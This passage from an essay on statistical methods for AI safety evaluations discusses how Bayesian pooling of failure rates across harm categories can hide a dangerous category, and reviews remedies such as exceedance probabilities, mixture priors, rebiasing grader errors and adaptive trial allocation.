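Many safety decisions depend on whether a failure rate is above some limit. For these decisions, the estimated rate may matter less than the *exceedance probability*, which is the posterior probability that the rate is above the limit. Credential theft had two failures in ten trials, and the probability that its failure rate exceeds 10% is about 91% under a uniform prior and 26% under the common prior. Fake reviews had no failures in ten trials, and their exceedance probability for the same limit is 31% under the uniform prior and 4% under the common prior.

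Neither prior is clearly right. The uniform prior is too pessimistic for a chatbot with any safety training, and the common prior assumes that credential theft resembles the other five categories, which is what the team wants to test. If the team reports both numbers, readers can at least see how much of the reassurance comes from pooling.

The team must also choose the exceedance probability at which it raises an alarm. The table shows the consequences of this choice for a limit of 10% under the common prior.

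| Alarm if the exceedance probability is above | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 20%, 10 trials | At a true rate of 5%, 10 trials | At a true rate of 20%, 50 trials | At a true rate of 5%, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 9% | 98% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.1% | 81% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 56% | under 0.1% |

It takes six failures in ten trials for the exceedance probability to reach an 80% cut-off. A lower cut-off makes sense when missing a danger is worse than investigating needlessly. If it is four times as bad, the team should act whenever the exceedance probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

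### Why good average coverage can hide a bad category

A pooled 95% interval can have 95% coverage on average and still almost always miss the true rate of an unusual category. Under the normal approximation, the interval extends $1.96\sqrt{w}\,s$ on each side of the pooled estimate, where $w$ is the weight on the category's own data and $s$ is the standard error of its raw value. With $w = 20\%$, coverage is nearly 100% for a category at the centre of the shared distribution, 99% at one standard deviation from the centre, 65% at two and about 5% at three. Average coverage is still 95% because few categories are far from the centre.

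The beta-binomial model behaves the same way. If the true failure rate for credential theft is 20%, the 95% credible interval contains it only when at least four of the ten trials fail, which happens 12% of the time. The common prior implies that fewer than one category in 500 has a failure rate above 20%, so even very poor coverage for such categories barely lowers average coverage.

Average coverage can also fall short if the true values don't follow a normal distribution. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that the usual 95% empirical Bayes interval can then have average coverage as low as 74%, and that the risk grows with the amount of shrinkage. The paper fixes this by widening the intervals enough to guarantee 95% average coverage for any distribution with the same variance. In its study of how US neighbourhoods affect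 children's later incomes, the widened intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long as the unpooled ones.

But this guarantee doesn't apply to each neighbourhood. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a method with 95% coverage for every unit can't make intervals more than about 15% shorter than the ordinary ones, so nearly all of the precision gained from pooling depends on accepting worse coverage for some units. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) uses the same robust intervals for subgroups in medical studies. Those intervals were 15% to 50% shorter than standard ones and averaged more than 95% coverage, but coverage can still be too low for particular subgroups.

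### Pooling the grader's errors instead of the failure rates

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, offer a way to get shorter intervals without assuming that the failure rates resemble one another. Their method starts from the same two ingredients as prediction-powered correction, an automated grader's rate for each category and a noisier estimate of its bias from human labels. Instead of subtracting the whole estimated bias, it subtracts only part of it:

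$$\text{rebiased rate} = \text{automated rate} - \frac{A}{A + \tau^2}\times\text{estimated bias},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the sampling variance of the estimated bias and $A$ is the variance of the true biases across categories, which the method learns from all the categories together. This version assumes that the biases centre on zero and that their estimates are independent of the automated rates.

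In the earlier example, full correction lowered the grader's rate from 8% to 4%. If the estimated bias of four points has a standard error of two points, and the grader's true biases have a standard deviation of two points, the formula subtracts only half of that estimate and gives 6%.

Pooling only the biases avoids pulling a category with an unusually high failure rate towards the others. Ling and colleagues tested the method on 298 comparisons between language models on LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two responses. They used 90% intervals, which should miss the true value 10% of the time. Intervals based on an automated grader alone missed it 65% of the time. With a normal distribution for the biases, the rebiased intervals missed it 11% of the time and were about 25% shorter than intervals from the human labels alone. With a more flexible distribution, they were 29%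 shorter but missed it 15% of the time.

The weak point is now a category where the grader is unusually biased, as Hu and colleagues' GPT-5 grader was for violence. There is reason to expect this in dangerous categories, because when a grader misses failures, the size of its bias usually depends on the true failure rate. Ling and colleagues' main coverage result assumes that it doesn't. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the observed rate is 1.6 points too high when the true rate is 1%, and 6.4 points too low when the true rate is 20%. A model that learned about bias from many safe categories would then correct the dangerous one too little, or even in the wrong direction. Rebiasing is promising for comparing systems, but for rare failures, each high-risk category still needs human labels.

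### How often smoothed disease maps detect raised risks

Epidemiologists have measured how often pooling hides a real danger. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, simulated disease counts for the 532 wards of Yorkshire, England. They gave some wards, either isolated or clustered, 1.5, 2 or 3 times the normal risk, and varied how common the disease was. They generated 100 datasets for each of 36 scenarios and fitted the BYM model, which smooths each ward's estimated risk towards those of its neighbours. A ward counted as detected if the model gave a probability above 80% that its risk was higher than normal.

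The table shows one isolated ward as the disease becomes more common. The second column converts the expected number of cases into the number of trials for a category with a normal failure rate of 5%.

| Expected cases at normal risk | Equivalent trials | Detected at 1.5 times the risk | At 2 times | At 3 times | Average estimate when the true risk is 3 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 107 | 8% | 30% | 74% | 1.3 |
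| 10.7 | 215 | 12% | 52% | 98% | 1.6 |
| 21.5 | 430 | 22% | 76% | 100% | 1.9 |
| 53.7 | 1,074 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 2.4 |

Even after the equivalent of more than 200 trials, the average estimate for a tripled risk was only about half the true value. The exceedance probability still detected the tripled risk almost every time, so it is a much better alarm than the estimate. It falsely flagged 10% or less of the normal wards.

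The method did worse in very small wards. One isolated ward had 0.84 expected cases, equivalent to about 17 trials. When its risk was three times normal, the method detected it in only 8% of the simulations, and the average estimate was 1.06 times normal. Credential theft has even less data, with ten trials. The comparison is rough because the six-category example doesn't use a BYM model, but there is little reason to expect a better result with so few trials.

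High-risk wards were easier to detect when neighbouring wards were also high-risk. A ward with 1.5 times the normal risk needed about 50 expected cases for a 50% chance of detection if it was isolated, and about 20 if it belonged to a cluster of four. A neighbour graph may therefore make a group of related dangerous categories easier to detect but an isolated one harder to detect.

Richardson and colleagues used the normal risk as their limit because smoothing leaves few estimates far above it, and they recommend a probability cut-off between 70% and 80%. A safety team can screen task categories the same way. There is a 77% probability that credential theft has a failure rate above the shared average of 5%, which is high enough to justify a closer look, even though the probability that its rate exceeds 10% is only 26%.

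### Heavy-tailed effects

One way to keep pooling from hiding an unusual category is to replace the normal distribution of category effects with one that has heavier tails, such as Student's t. A normal prior pulls an estimate harder the further it is from the average. With a t prior, the pull grows at first but then weakens, so an extreme category with enough data can stay near its raw failure rate.

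A prior with heavier tails makes almost no difference for a small category. With $\sigma = 0.73$ and the normal approximation to the data, the most probable failure rate for credential theft is 9.7% under both a normal prior and a t prior with four degrees of freedom and the same scale. With 20 failures in 100 trials, the normal prior gives 17.5% and the t prior gives 18.3%. Richardson and colleagues also tried a version of BYM with heavier tails and found no notable difference in its ability to detect raised risks.

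Michal, Freitas and Schmidt (2021), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for disease mapping that accounts for scaling*, get more encouraging results by adding a scale parameter for each area to the BYM2 model:

$$u_i = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\kappa_i}}\left(\sqrt{1-\phi}\;v_i + \sqrt{\phi}\;s_i^*\right).$$

A value of $\kappa_i$ below 1 gives area $i$ a larger variance, which lets its effect lie further from the average. If the whole 95% interval for $\kappa_i$ is below 1, the area is flagged as an outlier. A safety report could usefully list the categories flagged this way.

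A simulation study used 100 datasets with ten outliers planted among the 160 districts of Rio de Janeiro. The model version with a gamma prior on $\kappa_i$ found the planted outliers and flagged no other district. A second version, in which neighbouring districts had similar values of $\kappa_i$, missed one outlier 17% of the time and flagged the neighbour of another 21% of the time. On real data from the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic, the models flagged 19 districts and predicted the counts better than ordinary BYM2.

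That epidemic had more than 35,000 confirmed cases, or over 200 per district on average. These results suggest that heavy tails are worth using for large evaluations, where they have little downside and can stop a well-tested, unusual category from being shrunk toward the others, but they don't solve the problem of a category with ten trials.

### Letting a category opt out of pooling

A mixture prior goes further by allowing that a category may not belong in the pool at all. Medical researchers use this approach in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several diseases that share a genetic mutation. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, called EXNEX (exchangeability–nonexchangeability). Group $i$'s effect comes from the shared distribution with prior probability $\pi_i$, and otherwise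 from the group's own prior. The data then update the probability that the group belongs in the pool.

We can apply a simplified version to credential theft, using the common prior if the category belongs to the pool and a uniform prior if it does not. The table shows how the result changes with the starting probability.

| Data | Prior chance of opting out | Posterior chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
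| 2 / 10 | 10% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 2 / 10 | 50% | 54% | 17.1% |
| 20 / 100 | 10% | 40% | 17.7% |
| 20 / 100 | 50% | 86% | 19.9% |

Ten trials barely change the probability of opting out, so the estimate mostly reflects what the evaluator assumed. If the evaluator assumes 50-50 odds of opting out, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 10% is 61%, compared with 26% under full pooling. That caution may be sensible, but it comes from the prior rather than from new evidence that credential theft is an exception.

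Daniells and colleagues similarly criticize fixing $\pi_i$ at 50%, because the model then keeps too much probability on pooling groups that clearly differ. Their alternative treats a group as independent if its raw rate differs from every other group's by more than a chosen cut-off. For the remaining groups, it sets $\pi_i$ according to how similar their results are. In their simulations, this controlled false positives when one group was different and still had more power than analyzing each group separately.

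The cut-off is risky when some categories have very few trials. The raw rate for credential theft is 13 points from that of its nearest neighbour, phishing, so a 10-point cut-off would remove it from the pool. But a category with a true rate of 5% has at least two failures in ten trials about 9% of the time, so the cut-off would sometimes remove ordinary categories by chance. A dangerous category that happened to have no failures would look similar to identity fraud and stay in the pool. The cut-off is therefore better for flagging categories to investigate than for deciding which ones to pool.

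A category may also be unusual in only one respect. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* extends the mixture so that a group can share information about a drug's toxicity but not its efficacy, or vice versa. A safety team could use the same structure for a category that has a typical failure rate on plain requests but an unusually high one under jailbreaks.

### Dynamic borrowing

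Another approach lets the amount of pooling differ between parts of the model. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) applies it to school test scores. The model gives each state its own regression coefficients, such as the score gap between two ethnic groups, and estimates a separate between-state variance for each coefficient. It pools a coefficient heavily if its values are similar across states and lightly if they vary. In a safety evaluation, the effect of a jailbreak could vary widely across hazards while the effect of the prompt's language hardly varied.

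They compared this with a standard model that gives each state its own average but assumes the same group differences in every state. In simulations based on a US mathematics test, the new model's 95% intervals had 93% coverage for small groups of students. The standard model's intervals had 72% coverage when the states were similar and 50% when they weren't. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the new model raised coverage from 2% to 95% and reduced the average error from 18.6 points to 6.8.

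The improvement in coverage came with larger errors for the smallest groups. Among those with three students or fewer in the dissimilar states, the average error rose from 8.5 points to 22.3. Yavuz and Kaplan also found that the new model's errors shrank with sample size at about the same rate as those of unpooled estimates, so in this simulation the model was no more precise than using each group's own data.

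The comparison also understates how well ordinary pooling can work. The standard model had no term for a group that is unusual in one state, so it couldn't represent the Alaskan result. A hierarchical model with an effect for every category, like those in the six-category example, would at least allow such exceptions. Evaluators therefore need a model with a term for the kind of exception they are worried about, and enough data to estimate it.

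### Limiting how far an estimate may move

A blunter safeguard is to cap the shrinkage, as Efron and Morris did for their baseball players. A team could keep every pooled estimate within one standard error of the raw rate. The cap is easy to explain, and it protects large categories well because their standard errors are small.

For small categories, the cap's effect depends on the scale used. The raw rate for credential theft is 20% with a standard error of 12.6 percentage points, so the cap would allow any estimate down to 7.4% and leave the pooled estimate of 8.0% unchanged. On the logit scale, one standard error below 20% is 10.2%, so the cap would raise the estimate to that value. The cap also fails for fake reviews, where the raw rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the estimate could not move from zero at all.

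### Checking the model category by category

A *posterior predictive test* checks whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed data. For one category, the evaluator draws a failure rate from that category's posterior, simulates as many trials as were actually run, and repeats this many times. If the observed number of failures is extreme compared with the simulated counts, the model fits that category badly.

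This test is too lenient when the posterior includes the category's own results. For credential theft, the posterior gives about a 20% probability of two or more failures in ten trials. A stricter test leaves out the category's data and predicts its failures from the shared distribution, which lowers the probability to 10%, still unremarkable. With 20 failures in 100 trials, the stricter test would give 0.6%, a clear warning. An evaluator with hundreds of categories should expect a few such warnings by chance.

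This kind of test will not reveal a dangerous category that happened to produce no failures. Under the common prior, ten trials would produce no failures 63% of the time, so the result for fake reviews looks normal. If the true failure rate for fake reviews were 20%, the team would still see no failures in ten trials 11% of the time.

Held-out data have the same limitation, because keeping back five of the ten credential theft trials would leave too few to fit the model or to test it. The evaluator can instead adapt the test on well-measured earlier systems, suggested above for neighbour graphs. The evaluator repeatedly cuts the data for such a system's most dangerous category down to ten random trials and counts how often the pooled analysis would have raised an alarm. This measures how often the analysis would miss a dangerous category, which is the error that matters most, and shows how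 many trials the alarm needs.

### A cross-validation score that reports the right error

Cross-validation is more useful for choosing between models and estimating their overall accuracy. The evaluator splits each category's trials into, say, five parts, fits the model to four of them, and compares its estimates with the raw rates in the fifth. But those raw rates are noisy too. As Kawano and colleagues show, the average squared difference is

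$$\text{true squared error} + \text{variance of the held-out rate} - 2\times\text{covariance},$$

where the covariance is between the held-out rate and the model's estimate. The second term can be much larger than the first, so an accurate model looks inaccurate.

Part of the problem comes from splitting the data, and the variation between the five parts is enough to correct it. The rest comes from the sample as a whole. If a category's full sample happens to contain too many failures, all five parts will tend to have too many, and models that stay close to the misleading raw rate will score better than they should. Kawano and colleagues correct this by subtracting the sampling variance of the full raw rate and adding twice the covariance between that rate and the model's estimate. For a model that pools raw rates, this covariance is approximately the posterior variance, so the correction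 needs no extra data.

They tested the score on their 63 categories of chatbot ratings, drawing 100 samples and using four methods to choose among seven estimators.

| Validation method | True error of the chosen estimator (points) | Reported error as a multiple of the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
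| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Naive cross-validation chose equally good estimators, but it made them look four times less accurate than they were. A team that used it might reject an adequate model or run far more trials than it needed. The debiased score gives a realistic idea of whether the evaluation was large enough.

The score averages over categories, however, so a team can't use it to tell whether one category has a large error. Suppose 63 equally weighted categories all have a typical error of 1.5 points. If the error in one rose to 10 points, the overall figure would rise only to about 1.9. A good score is a reason to trust the overall profile, but the team still needs exceedance probabilities and separate checks for the hazards it cares about most.

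### Running more trials where the decision is uncertain

Running 40 more credential theft trials would bring the total to 50. If the true rate were 20%, the team would expect about ten failures in total, and the probability that the rate exceeds 10% would rise from 26% to 82%, even with full pooling. If the true rate were 5%, the team would expect about four failures, and the probability would fall to 11%.

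Kher and colleagues give a rule for choosing which prompt to run next. Let $q$ be the probability that a rate is above the limit. The uncertainty about the decision is $q(1-q)$, which is greatest at $q = 50\%$. The rule calculates how much one more run of each prompt would reduce this uncertainty on average, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction. It needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly on two benchmarks for AI agents. It helped little on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, because the model refused nearly all of them, which left few uncertain cases to concentrate on.

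They don't pool the prompts, but the same calculation works for pooled categories. In the six-category example, with a limit of 10%, the pooled model puts the next trial in credential theft, where the expected reduction is about ten times as large as anywhere else. With separate uniform priors, the next trial should go to fake reviews instead. Because pooling has made the team confident that fake reviews are safe, the rule would assign trials to other categories, and if the team is wrong, the mistake could last for a long time.

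Running a minimum number of trials in every high-risk category would prevent pooling from hiding a dangerous one. After 28 trials without a failure, the probability that a category's failure rate exceeds 10% is below 5% even under a uniform prior, so the team can rule out a rate that high without relying on the other categories.
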